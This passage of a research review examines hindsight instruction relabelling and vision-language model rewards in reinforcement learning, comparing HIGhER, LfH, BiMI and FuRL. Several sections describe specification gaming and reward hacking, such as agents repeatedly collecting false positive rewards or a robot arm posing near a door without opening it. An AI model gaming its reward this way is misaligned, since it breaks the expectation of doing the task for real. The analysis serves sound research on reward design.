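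Cideron and colleagues tested HIGhER in a BabyAI room of ten by ten cells with ten objects. There are 300 possible objects, 240 of which are used for training. The agent receives an instruction such as "fetch a tiny light blue ball" and sees a seven-by-seven area in front of it. The episode ends when it picks up any object or after 40 steps. The researchers trained the agent with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

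After 5 million steps, DQN alone still succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time, roughly as often as an agent that picked up the first of the ten objects it met. With a program writing perfect labels, DQN quickly reached 40 per cent and kept improving. HIGhER started relabelling after 1,000 successes, when its generator got about 18 per cent of held-out instructions right. The agent's success rate then rose quickly and nearly matched the rate with perfect labels. By the end, the generator was 78 per cent accurate.

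The two networks improve each other, since a better agent produces more verified pairs and a better generator produces more correct labels. The contents of the replay buffer reflect this. Excluding episodes that ran out of time, 40 per cent of the buffer was relabelled steps and 10 per cent was steps from real successes when relabelling began. After 5 million steps, 15 per cent was relabelled steps and 60 per cent was steps from real successes.

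Cideron and colleagues also trained an agent with a handwritten partial reward of 0.25 for each attribute that the chosen object shared with the instruction. At first, this agent learned about as quickly as the one with perfect labels, but the researchers had to specify in the reward code which attributes mattered, whereas HIGhER needed only the ordinary success signal.

### How accurate the labels must be

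An accuracy of 18 per cent can still be useful. Cideron and colleagues tested how much error the agent could tolerate by taking the perfect labels and changing each attribute with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50 per cent, only 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of labels were completely correct, yet the agent performed 80 per cent as well as with perfect labels. Even at 80 per cent, it did better than DQN alone.

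Partly correct labels are still informative. At 50 per cent noise, a label has on average two correct attributes out of four, and on average only 1.7 are needed to distinguish an object from the others in the room. If the wrong words are random and there are more than two colours, the right colour appears more often than any single wrong one. Systematic errors would not average out in this way.

The paper is unclear about what reward a wrongly labelled episode receives. According to the abstract, relabelled episodes get a positive reward, but the pseudocode recalculates the reward with the environment's own function, which would give zero to any wrong label. The noise test suggests that the positive reward was automatic. At 80 per cent noise, only about one label in 600 is completely correct, so recalculated rewards would almost always be zero and could hardly have helped.

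In this environment, the accuracy threshold was unnecessary. Agents that started relabelling after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 successes, when their generators were about 0, 20 and 50 per cent accurate respectively, all reached similar final success rates. Cideron and colleagues still recommend checking accuracy first, because poor labels might do more damage in other environments.

HIGhER needs some successful episodes to train its generator. If one episode in ten succeeds by luck, 1,000 successes take about 10,000 episodes. In the block world of Misra and colleagues, where random behaviour hardly ever brought the blocks closer to the goal, the generator would have almost nothing to learn from. HER with coordinates doesn't have this problem, because it can relabel the first failure. Cideron and colleagues suggest adding an exploration bonus or human demonstrations.

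*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) tried the same idea with a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of two objects. Its generator reads the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. On the hardest version, with nine colours and three shapes, the arm succeeded about 65 per cent of the time with learned labels, 40 per cent without relabelling, and 30 per cent with perfect labels.

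Surprisingly, perfect labels did worse than none, while labels that were 70 to 85 per cent accurate did better. Röder and colleagues suggest that errors made the policy more robust and the labels more varied. They also point out that a robot may understand "touch the green cube" but move badly and hit the blue one. Relabelling then treats the clumsy movements as a correct response to "blue", but learned labels would do that too. Adding errors to the perfect labels at the same rate as in the learned ones would test more directly whether errors help. With five runs per method, some of the difference may be due to chance.

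### Labels from a pretrained model

Sumers and colleagues avoided the need for early successes by using Flamingo, a pretrained VLM, to write the labels. Their agent acted in a simulated house and had already learned to lift objects by imitating people. To keep it from learning the names of the ten test objects, they removed every training episode that mentioned them. They then recorded about 10,000 episodes with the instruction "lift an object", showed Flamingo the last image of each, and asked what the object was. They used the answer as the new instruction and trained the agent to imitate the relabelled episodes.

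The agent's success rate at lifting the named object rose from 7.1 to 64.4 per cent, compared with 97.9 per cent with correct labels. Changing the question can also change what an agent learns from the same episodes. With five objects in random colours, asking for the object's name produced an agent that followed names 83.0 per cent of the time, and asking for its colour produced one that followed colours 80.6 per cent of the time.

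When the prompt included 32 labelled examples, the share of labels with the correct name rose from 54.7 to 77.2 per cent, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4 to 52.9 per cent. Without examples, Flamingo's mistakes were usually irrelevant phrases that named none of the ten objects, which wasted the episode. With examples, it guessed one of the ten names when it was uncertain, and a wrong guess teaches the agent to do the wrong thing, such as lifting a chair when someone asks for a car.

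The agent's success therefore depends most on precision, which is how often a label such as "lift a car" is correct when it appears. Across ten objects and four sets of labels, Sumers and colleagues estimated that precision had nearly ten times the effect of overall accuracy on the agent's success. When Flamingo was given examples, discarding the half of its labels with the lowest confidence raised the agent's success rate from 52.9 to 78.6 per cent. Without examples, the rate rose only from 64.4 to 66.1 per cent, because Flamingo's confidence was a poorer guide to which labels were wrong.

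### Learning from a robot's failed attempts

Sumers and colleagues relabelled one batch of episodes and then trained on it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents LfH, a method for training vision-language-action models that relabels failures while the policy is still learning.

LfH builds on GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all fail, because they all get the same reward. LfH finds an instruction under which their rewards differ.

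When a group's average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one failed attempt at random. A VLM receives the video of that attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It first decides whether the gripper touched anything, and can answer "Nothing" if the gripper only hovered or stayed idle. Otherwise, the VLM writes a short instruction that matches what the robot did. A separate prompt is then used to judge whether each attempt in the group completed this new instruction, with a reward of 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure.

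For example, suppose all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, but in two of them the agent puts the tape in the bowl. If all eight are relabelled "put the tape in the bowl", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the two successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. All eight need the same new instruction because otherwise their rewards would not be comparable.

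GRPO also has to correct for the robot having followed a different instruction when it acted. For each step so far, the exact correction divides the probability of the robot's action under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. A hundred ratios of 0.94, for example, multiply to about 0.002. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and a tenth of the products made up 69 per cent of the total weight. Training with this correction did worse than GRPO alone.

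LfH uses only the current step's ratio, which had a median of 0.94. This ignores how the new instruction would have changed earlier actions, and so which situations the robot would have reached. The bias is small if the two instructions lead to similar behaviour. LfH adds the relabelled term to the ordinary GRPO objective and caps it so that a few bad labels can't dominate an update.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

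The main tests used LIBERO-PRO tasks that kept familiar scenes but changed what the robot had to do. LfH matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps instead of about 30, which meant 384 attempts instead of 1,920 on three of the four task sets. It kept 70 to 80 per cent of groups for training, while GRPO kept 20 to 40 per cent. It also beat GRPO with progress rewards from Robometer, which score only progress towards the original instruction.

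These averages measure improvement relative to each task's starting success rate. A rise from 2 to 10 per cent counts as a gain of 4, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent counts as 1, so tasks the robot could barely do at first have a large influence on the average. The absolute differences can be modest. On one set of tasks, the success rate after 20 steps was 29.1 per cent with LfH and 22.8 per cent with GRPO.

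A separate task, closing a microwave, shows the benefit more clearly because the initial policy never succeeded. GRPO's success rate stayed at zero, while LfH reached 60 per cent by step 60 and eventually 94 per cent by learning from attempts that the VLM relabelled as "pull the microwave door open" or "put the mug inside the microwave". When Xu and colleagues repeated the training with the new instructions shuffled between groups, but with the same videos and rewards, success fell to zero, so the instructions had to match the behaviour. Random rewards, paraphrases of the original instruction, and VLM scores for the original instruction also gave little improvement over GRPO on LIBERO-PRO.

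In a test on a real Franka robot arm, the task was to put a green container in a bowl, and a person judged success. The initial policy often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction. After 160 attempts, LfH succeeded 56 per cent of the time and GRPO 22 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from one task and one training run per method.

The VLM makes this approach compute-intensive. Labelling took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors, although a much smaller VLM kept most of the benefit in simulation. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made learning less efficient. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a related method for agents that navigate buildings. A VLM writes an instruction for the whole route, and a further step checks the instruction's meaning.

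### Relabelling the answers of language models

Relabelling can also be applied to a language model's answers. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) check each answer against the known solution and use a script to rewrite the instruction to match the result. If the answer is wrong, the new instruction asks for a wrong answer. They then train the model on the rewritten pairs with ordinary supervised learning, so it learns from its mistakes without treating them as good answers.

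On 12 reasoning tasks, their method averaged about 68 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for imitating only the correct answers and 35 per cent for PPO. More than half of the advantage over imitation comes from two tasks about tracking shuffled objects. Relabelling alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the method also includes a term that keeps the model's answers varied. Without that term, accuracy on a geometry task fell from 90.3 to 47.2 per cent, below the 66.7 per cent for imitation.

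The approach doesn't transfer easily to robots. When Xu and colleagues adapted it to one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the robot succeeded only 1.5 per cent of the time after 20 steps.

Later methods for language models choose the new instruction more carefully. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) deletes the requirements that an answer didn't meet. If a model is told to write a three-line poem that rhymes, and it writes three lines that don't, the new instruction is just to write a three-line poem. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs by language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every claim in it and two other language models are confident that the run achieved it, though both models can still make the same mistake.

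### What a wrong label teaches, and whether an agent can exploit it

Shaping changes the score for the instruction the agent received, whereas relabelling keeps that score and rewards the behaviour under a different instruction. If an agent told to fetch a red key fetches a red ball instead, Cideron and colleagues' partial reward would give it something. Relabelling gives it nothing for "fetch the red key" and the full reward for "fetch the red ball". If the new label is correct, the full reward is the ground-truth reward for that instruction, so there is no bonus to cancel later.

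Relabelling helps less directly than shaping, because learning to fetch a ball helps the agent fetch a key only if the policy shares what it learns between instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing each sentence with a code that had no words in common with the others. The codes worked as well as sentences when there were few instructions, but much worse when there were many.

When the generator mislabels an episode, the agent is rewarded for an instruction it didn't fulfil. Cideron and colleagues say that HIGhER doesn't alter the optimal policy, but this holds only when the labels are correct. If the generator consistently calls purple balls blue, the agent learns that fetching a purple ball fulfils "fetch the blue ball". Wrong labels are a greater risk here than in potential-based shaping. Müller and Kudenko's agents still learned when every answer used to compute the potential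 was wrong, whereas LfH didn't learn to close the microwave at all when its labels were shuffled.

An agent has less to gain from exploiting a relabeller than from exploiting a classifier that scores its current task, because fooling the relabeller earns a reward for a different instruction. But the relabeller's mistake can still mislead the agent when it is given that other instruction. Suppose HIGhER's generator labels anything picked up in a certain corner as a blue ball. When told to fetch the blue ball, the agent goes to that corner and picks up a grey key. The environment gives no reward, but the generator may relabel the failure as "fetch the blue ball" again. The buffer then holds the same actions as both a failure and a success. If the two copies are equally common, the estimated value of those actions is about 0.5 instead of zero, which may still be higher than the value of anything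 else the agent has tried.

LfH partly prevents this by keeping the original reward when the new instruction matches the original, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. This check doesn't catch paraphrases, so the VLM could still count a failure as a success at the same task. The ground-truth reward for the original instruction would still discourage the behaviour that the relabelled reward encourages.

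Sumers and colleagues' agent had no ground-truth reward to correct it. When they asked Flamingo whether objects were food or toys, the model often labelled the simulated food as toys, apparently because it looked like toy food. The agent trained on those labels chose the right category only 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. More training on the same labels would only have reinforced the mistake. Adding a few labelled examples of food and toys to the prompt raised the agent's success rate to about 85 per cent.

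## How false positive rewards harm learning (Huang and colleagues, 2023 and 2024)

When a relabeller makes a mistake, the agent goes wrong on an instruction other than the one it was following. When a classifier scores the instruction the agent is following, a false positive rewards the agent immediately, and the agent can go back to collect the reward again. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that such rewards can leave an agent worse off than if it had no language reward. They say earlier studies missed this by comparing language rewards with weak alternatives. LEARN's agents, for example, beat agents that had only the sparse reward, which is a weak baseline in a game as hard to explore as Montezuma's Revenge.

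An intrinsic reward is a stronger alternative. Huang and colleagues combined PPO with RND (random network distillation), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the instruction.

### Three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge

The experiments used three rooms of the game and instructions from players' forums. In room A2, the agent must climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull, fetch a key and return to a locked door. In room A1 it must pass laser gates, and in room B3 it must collect a torch.

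One language reward came from a classifier trained on about 5,000 of the clips that Goyal and colleagues collected. Even at its best precision, 67 per cent, about a third of its positive predictions were wrong. The other language rewards came from a program that compared the agent's play with a list of correct trajectories for each sentence. With this program, Huang and colleagues could add a known kind of error to an otherwise perfect reward.

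Huang and colleagues were mainly concerned with partial matches. "Cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object, and an agent that cuts something else matches only the action. A network trained by small adjustments tends to give such behaviour an intermediate score instead of zero. The program imitated this by giving a reward of 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Its most lenient version also ignored the order of the sentences.

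The table shows each method's learning score, which counts wins throughout training, so earlier and more frequent wins raise it. Each percentage is the share of ten runs that reached the goal.

| Language reward added to PPO and RND | Room A2 | Room A1 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 (100%) | 0.201 (100%) | 0.817 (100%) |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.571 (100%) | 0.433 (100%) | 0.821 (100%) |
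| Partial matches too, in order | 0.165 (70%) | 0.225 (50%) | 0.161 (100%) |
| Partial matches too, in any order | 0 (0%) | 0.152 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Learned classifier | 0 (0%) | 0.174 (40%) | 0.033 (10%) |

Rewarding partial matches hurt the agents far more than the perfect reward had helped them. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, agents in A2 kept following the last one, walking left to the door, without the key they needed to open it. In this case of specification gaming, the agents kept pursuing a reward they could reach early, even though Huang and colleagues had set the rewards so that a full match always earned more in total than a partial one.

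PPO without RND failed in every room. With the perfect language reward added, it succeeded in all ten runs in A2 and scored 0.287. That is a large improvement over PPO alone, but less than half of RND's score without any language reward. This supports the complaint about weak baselines.

However, the score counts wins whether or not the agent followed the instructions, so the experiment shows only which agents clear the room fastest. In A2, the RND agents found a shortcut, jumping straight to the rope instead of taking the ladder. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why even a perfect language reward slowed learning there. But an agent that skips the ladder has disobeyed the first sentence of the instructions.

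Huang and colleagues concede that agents with language rewards learned faster in the easier room, A1, but their figures clearly support this only for the perfect reward. Agents rewarded by the learned classifier still did slightly worse there than agents with no language reward.

### Why similarity scores overpay

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for the source of the false positives in pretrained vision-language models. Many of these models turn a video and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors. The reward is their cosine similarity:

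cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how much the video and the sentence have in common, but a small difference between them can decide whether the agent succeeded.

One fault, which the paper calls state entanglement, is that different outcomes get similar scores if similar words describe them. Its example is "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". If a vector simply counted the words take, red, blue and pill, the two instructions would be (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 2/3. An agent that took the wrong pill would then earn two thirds of the full reward. Real models learn their vectors instead of counting words, but they can still put more weight on the shared words than on the one that differs.

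The other fault, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several parts. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may earn a high score for only picking up the tool. If the two parts have perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and the model represents the whole instruction as a + b, then doing only the first part scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. This representation also ignores order, because a + b equals b + a, which is dangerous for an instruction like "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance".

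Huang and colleagues tested for both faults by altering matched pairs of videos and instructions. They played videos backwards and put "do not" in front of instructions. They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order of the videos or the sentences, or removed one part. The altered pairs still scored high, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models with similar pairs as negative examples.

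Some high scores in this test were correct. One alteration kept the video of both tasks but only the first instruction, so the agent in the video did carry out the instruction, along with the second task. The negated and reordered pairs are better evidence of false positives, because the video usually no longer shows the agent following the instruction.

### Rewards for falling off cliffs

The researchers then trained agents with two such reward models. One, which they call Pixl2R, compares the latest frame with the instruction, while the other, ELLM-, compares a stretch of recent frames with it. ELLM- is a reduced version of ELLM, an earlier system in which a language model proposes the goals. ELLM- takes its goals from a fixed walkthrough instead.

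Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the tests used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and a Minigrid task in which the agent visits objects in a set order. The rival was DEIR, another intrinsic reward for novel observations. Scores combine the success rates on individual subtasks:

| Method | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
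| PPO with DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| PPO with Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 | −49% |
| PPO with ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

Both language rewards also did worse than PPO without any extra reward in all three games. In Montezuma, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. Many settled for the easiest rewarded behaviour, such as moving in a direction the instruction mentioned. There were also many false negatives in Minigrid, where the plain coloured shapes look nothing like the photographs the models were pretrained on.

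The Montezuma scores differ less than the percentages suggest. The formula is

score = exp[(1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_k)] − 1,

where s_k is the success rate on instruction k and N is the number of instructions, 97 in this game. If the rates are in per cent, as in the original Crafter benchmark, mastering three instructions and failing all the others gives a score of about 0.15. So none of these agents got far.

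Crafter has a different problem, because its fixed walkthrough leads to a diamond but doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions held the agent back, so even a perfect classifier might have done harm. Leaving Crafter out hardly changes the average, though, and Pixl2R would still be 48 per cent below DEIR.

High accuracy on recorded videos did not prevent the losses. In Crafter, ELLM-'s classifier had a reported precision of 98 per cent and a recall, the share of correct pairs it accepts, of 97 per cent. (Its F1 score, which combines the two, should then be about 0.98, but the paper gives 0.85, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) The recordings came from expert players, who rarely make the mistakes that a learning agent often makes, such as falling off cliffs, so the classifier had the least training on those mistakes.

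### The rewards were not potentials

LEARN and the original PixL2R rewarded the agent for changes in the classifier's score. According to the pseudocode in the 2024 appendix, Huang and colleagues' versions instead add the score itself, multiplied by a constant, to the reward at every step. Once the amounts added for one sentence total 2.0, the program moves on to the next sentence.

At a score of 0.5 per step, the agent earns the full reward for a sentence in four steps, whatever it is doing, and the program then treats the instruction as complete. Before scaling, the 97 sentences in Montezuma could give a total reward of about 194. In the paper's formal description of the task, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

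Under potential-based shaping, an agent whose score stayed at 0.5 would earn nothing or receive a small penalty. Using raw scores as rewards doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and collecting false positives can become the best available strategy.

The poor results for "Pixl2R" are therefore evidence against this way of rewarding the agent, and weaker evidence against the published PixL2R. Huang and colleagues also replaced PixL2R's network with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. In Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments, learned scores worked better as a potential than as a direct reward, which suggests that the way scores are turned into rewards matters in practice.

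Huang and colleagues (2023) claim that their language reward is "approximately" potential-based, with the number of completed subgoals as the potential. The exact formula would subtract a small amount at every step after a subgoal is completed. With γ = 0.99 and three subgoals done, that amount is 3/0.99 − 3, or about 0.03. The program's rules give only fixed rewards of 1 or 0.5, with no such subtraction and no correction at the end of the episode, so the guarantee for potential-based rewards doesn't apply to them.

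### Whether false positives are worse than false negatives

Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by damaging a perfect reward for reaching subgoals in two ways. One version removed x per cent of the rewarded states. The other kept them all but added one-off rewards of 0.1 at locations covering x per cent of the map. The added rewards reduced the agent's final score more than the missing ones did.

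However, the two versions contain different amounts of error. Suppose there are 10 subgoals worth 1 each, and 500 locations. At x = 20, the first version loses 2 rewards, worth 2 in total, while the second gains 100 false ones, worth 10 in total. The result therefore shows that small false rewards spread over a map are harmful, but not that one false positive does more damage than one false negative.

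The 2023 experiments offer another comparison. Leaving intermediate steps out of the instructions, which removes some correct rewards, made no significant difference to learning. Having no language reward amounts to withholding all the correct ones, and RND agents still did well without them. But these agents had another source of guidance. Without RND, taking the perfect language reward away in room A2 reduced success from 100 per cent to zero. False negatives are cheap when something else leads the agent to the goal, and can be fatal when nothing does. (The 2024 appendix reprints the averages from these experiments, so they do not count as a second confirmation.)

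The 2023 paper also gave a proof that false positives slow learning. The 2024 appendix contains a version of that argument marked as deprecated, after a reviewer found it problematic. The replacement argument starts with a reason to expect intermediate rewards to help. Without rewards, learning resembles a random walk through the policy's parameters, and covering a distance D takes about D² steps. With a reward after each quarter of the distance, it takes about 4 × (D/4)² = D²/4 steps. This assumes that the instructions mark a fairly direct route to a good policy, but the shortcut in room A2 shows that they don't always do so.

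The rest of the argument uses a framework by Cheng and colleagues (2021). A heuristic h(s) estimates the optimal value V*(s). The agent trains on the reward r + (1 − β)γh(s'), where β is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor falls from γ to βγ. It therefore looks less far ahead and relies on h for the rest. Changing the problem in this way introduces a bias of at most (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂), where

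B₁ = E_optimal Σ (βγ)^(t−1) [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)],

B₂ = E_agent Σ γ^(t−1) [h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)].

Ṽ* is the best possible value in the changed problem. The first average is taken over the optimal policy's trajectories, and the second over the agent's own.

Underestimates increase B₁, but missing rewards can add only a limited amount because h cannot fall below zero here. Overestimates increase B₂, and the agent can increase that sum further by seeking out the states that h overrates. This is a good reason to worry more about false positives, since an agent learns to visit the states that produce them and has no reason to return to a state that gave no reward.

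Huang and colleagues make a stronger formal claim, that underestimates leave the bound intact because B₂ cannot be positive when h is "pessimistic". This condition requires every state to have an action for which the average of r + γh(s') is at least h(s). They treat it as equivalent to never overestimating V*, but it is stricter.

A false negative can also break the bound. For example, if γ = 0.9, a state two moves from a goal worth 1 has a true value of 0.9, and the next state has a true value of 1. If the classifier recognises the first state but misses the second, h is 0.9 and then 0, so neither value is too high. But the best action from the first state gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is less than 0.9, so the condition fails. At β = 0.5, Ṽ* for the first state is only 0.45, so that state adds a positive term to B₂.

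The argument also assumes that particular states show whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction. The appendix defines h as V* times a factor between 0 and 1, which could never overestimate V*, so the definition excludes the overestimates the theorem is about. The published training code keeps the discount at γ instead of lowering it to βγ. Even without these gaps, a larger upper bound would prove only that the guarantee is weaker, not that learning is slower, so most of the evidence that false positive rewards harm learning comes from the experiments.

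### BiMI: paying once, and less for frequent signals

Huang and colleagues' 2024 remedy is BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), which replaces the running score with a yes-or-no decision. They set the threshold by scoring a collection of correct pairs and choosing a level that at least 90 per cent of them should pass. When the agent's score for the current sentence reaches the threshold, the agent receives one reward and moves on to the next sentence.

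The 90 per cent guarantee limits false negatives, but wrong pairs can also pass, and most will if the classifier gives them high scores. (The pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would accept only about a tenth of those pairs. The reported recall of 95 per cent or more suggests that the experiments set the threshold at the low end of those scores.) The protection against false positives comes mainly from giving the reward only once, since an agent can no longer collect more by staying where it is.

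BiMI also makes a deduction for signals that fire too often. The payment is

r = max(1[score ≥ threshold] − p(l), 0),

where the first term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The second, p(l), is the fraction of steps on which the signal for instruction l fired under the previous version of the policy. If the signal for "climb the ladder" fires on 95 per cent of steps, it is hardly informative, and the agent gets 0.05. If it fires on 2 per cent, the agent gets 0.98.

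Frequency is only a rough sign of error, though. If a cliff triggers a false positive for a few steps per episode, the agent still receives almost the full reward. The deduction also penalises the agent in Crafter for drinking water, which it has to keep doing to survive.

Crafter was also where BiMI did worst. Pixl2R's score fell by 15 per cent, although with the one-time payment alone it had risen by 14 per cent. In Minigrid, by contrast, BiMI raised Pixl2R's score by a reported 199 per cent, and in Montezuma by 14 per cent. Adding DEIR produced much better results:

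| Method | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's infrequent rewards give the agent fixed points to aim for, while DEIR guides it between them. In Montezuma, the rewards became concentrated at important places, and agents got the key in the first room more often. In Minigrid, adding the raw similarity scores to DEIR had lowered its score from 55.5 to 17.3.

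The percentages in the paper use the failing language rewards as the baseline. By the standard of the 2023 paper, the relevant comparison is with DEIR alone. Against that baseline, the full combination improved performance by more than half in Montezuma, changed it very little in Minigrid and made it much worse in Crafter. BiMI removes much of the damage, but the instructions clearly helped in only one of the three games.

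### Correcting the reward during training

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found similar problems with a simulated robot arm. On ten Meta-World tasks, they added the similarity between the camera image and the instruction to the sparse reward. Average success fell from 37 to 28 per cent with LIV, a vision-language model, but was 38 per cent with CLIP, so whether raw scores do harm may depend on the model. There were only five runs per task, so the nine-point difference is weak evidence.

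In their door-opening example, the arm moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. This final position looked right, so the arm had no incentive to leave it. When the arm learned from the similarity score alone, it failed on all ten tasks.

FuRL adds two small networks to the frozen vision-language model, one for images and one for text, and trains them on the agent's own attempts. An image o⁺ from a successful attempt should score at least δ higher than an image o⁻ from a failed one. The loss is

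max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ).

For example, if δ is 0.1, the failed image scores 0.6 and the successful one scores 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Training then raises the successful image's score relative to the failed one's. Later images from a successful attempt should also score higher than earlier ones.

This requires at least one success, and an agent stuck beside a closed door may never succeed. FuRL therefore alternates within each episode between this agent and a second one that learns only from the sparse reward. The second agent can move the arm away from a place where the first agent got stuck. Before the first success, FuRL also ranks images by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

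Alternating between agents raised average success from 28 to 54 per cent. Correcting the scores after the first success raised it to 70 per cent, and adding the goal picture raised it to 76. When the goals moved between episodes, FuRL's advantage was smaller, at 65 per cent compared with 50 per cent for the sparse reward alone. No method succeeded on any run at picking up and placing an object or at inserting a peg.

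### Later evidence

More recent vision-language models can answer a question about a video directly, but they still give false positive rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a pretrained model gave yes-or-no rewards on a nut-assembly task. It often gave the reward for success too early, and the agent learned to collect these rewards without ever completing the task. This result independently supports Huang and colleagues' main finding with a different type of score.

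A strict threshold also helped in *VLAW* (2026), which fine-tunes a vision-language model to judge robot videos. The model's plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives, though this was checked on only 40 human-labelled videos. A DeepMind study of vision-language rewards, covered in the next section, observed no gaming of the reward.

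*RoboReward* (2026), by contrast, treats both false positives and false negatives as serious, because false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour and false negatives weaken the signal for the right one. It shows a model giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the two error rates together for language models that answer questions. If a checker rejects correct answers with probability n and accepts wrong ones with probability p, the average reward is 1 − n for a correct answer and p for a wrong one. The difference is 1 − n − p, so equal increases in either rate weaken the signal equally.

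That symmetry holds when errors are random, but not when a classifier always gives a reward at the same cliff, because the agent can find the cliff and keep using it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model was trained with wrong answers from the original model as its labels. It earned 149 per cent more reward on average than with correct labels, because it already tended to give those answers, and it explored less. The damage from a false positive therefore depends on how easily the learner can find and repeat the behaviour that triggers it.

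### Whether the errors shrink

AGILE seems to contradict the finding that false positives harm learning. Its agent learned quickly despite many false positives early in training, and Bahdanau and colleagues thought these errors might even have helped.

Those errors did not last, because AGILE's classifier kept training on the agent's behaviour. Huang and colleagues' classifiers were fixed before the agent began to learn, so a cliff that triggered a false reward at the start continued to trigger it. BiMI's deduction lowers some of these rewards, but it depends on how often a signal fires, not on whether the agent succeeded.

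FuRL provides some evidence that correction during training matters. The agents alternated in both versions, so the increase from 54 to 70 per cent came from adjusting the scores to the agent's own successes and failures. Huang and colleagues considered that fine-tuning a large vision-language model during reinforcement learning would take too much computation, but FuRL trains only the two small networks. Unlike AGILE, it needs a ground-truth reward to tell successes from failures.

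This evidence shows that an agent can recover from early false positives if they stop, but not that they are helpful. A direct test would give two agents the same false positives at the start of training, then gradually withdraw them from only one agent. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the AGILE and FuRL papers ran that comparison.

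## Asking a pretrained vision-language model whether the task is done

AGILE and FuRL corrected their classifiers with examples from the task the agent was learning. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used no such examples. They froze CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and trained agents whose only reward was CLIP's yes-or-no classification of whether the agent had reached the goal. They used the ground-truth reward only to measure how well the agents did.

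### Comparing the instruction with decoys

CLIP scores an image against a sentence by cosine similarity, and using that score directly as a reward has the faults that Huang and colleagues described. Baumli and colleagues instead check whether the instruction fits the image better than a set of decoys, which are other instructions from the same environment. Let c(o, l) be the similarity between image o and sentence l. The estimated probability that the agent has achieved l is

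p = exp(c(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(c(o, l')/τ),

where the sum covers the instruction and all the decoys. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity count. If p is above a threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives nothing and carries on.

Suppose the instruction is to open the calculator on a phone, and the decoys are sentences about the clock and the email app. With τ = 0.02 and β = 0.8, some made-up similarity scores would give these rewards:

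| What the screen shows | Calculator sentence | Clock sentence | Email sentence | p for the calculator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Home screen | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Clock | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the top row, dividing the scores by 0.02 gives 15, 13.5 and 11, so p = e^15 / (e^15 + e^13.5 + e^11), or about 0.81. The calculator sentence scores almost as high on the home screen as on the calculator, but p falls by more than half. p depends only on the differences between the sentences' scores, so anything that raises all the scores equally, such as the outline of a phone, doesn't change it.

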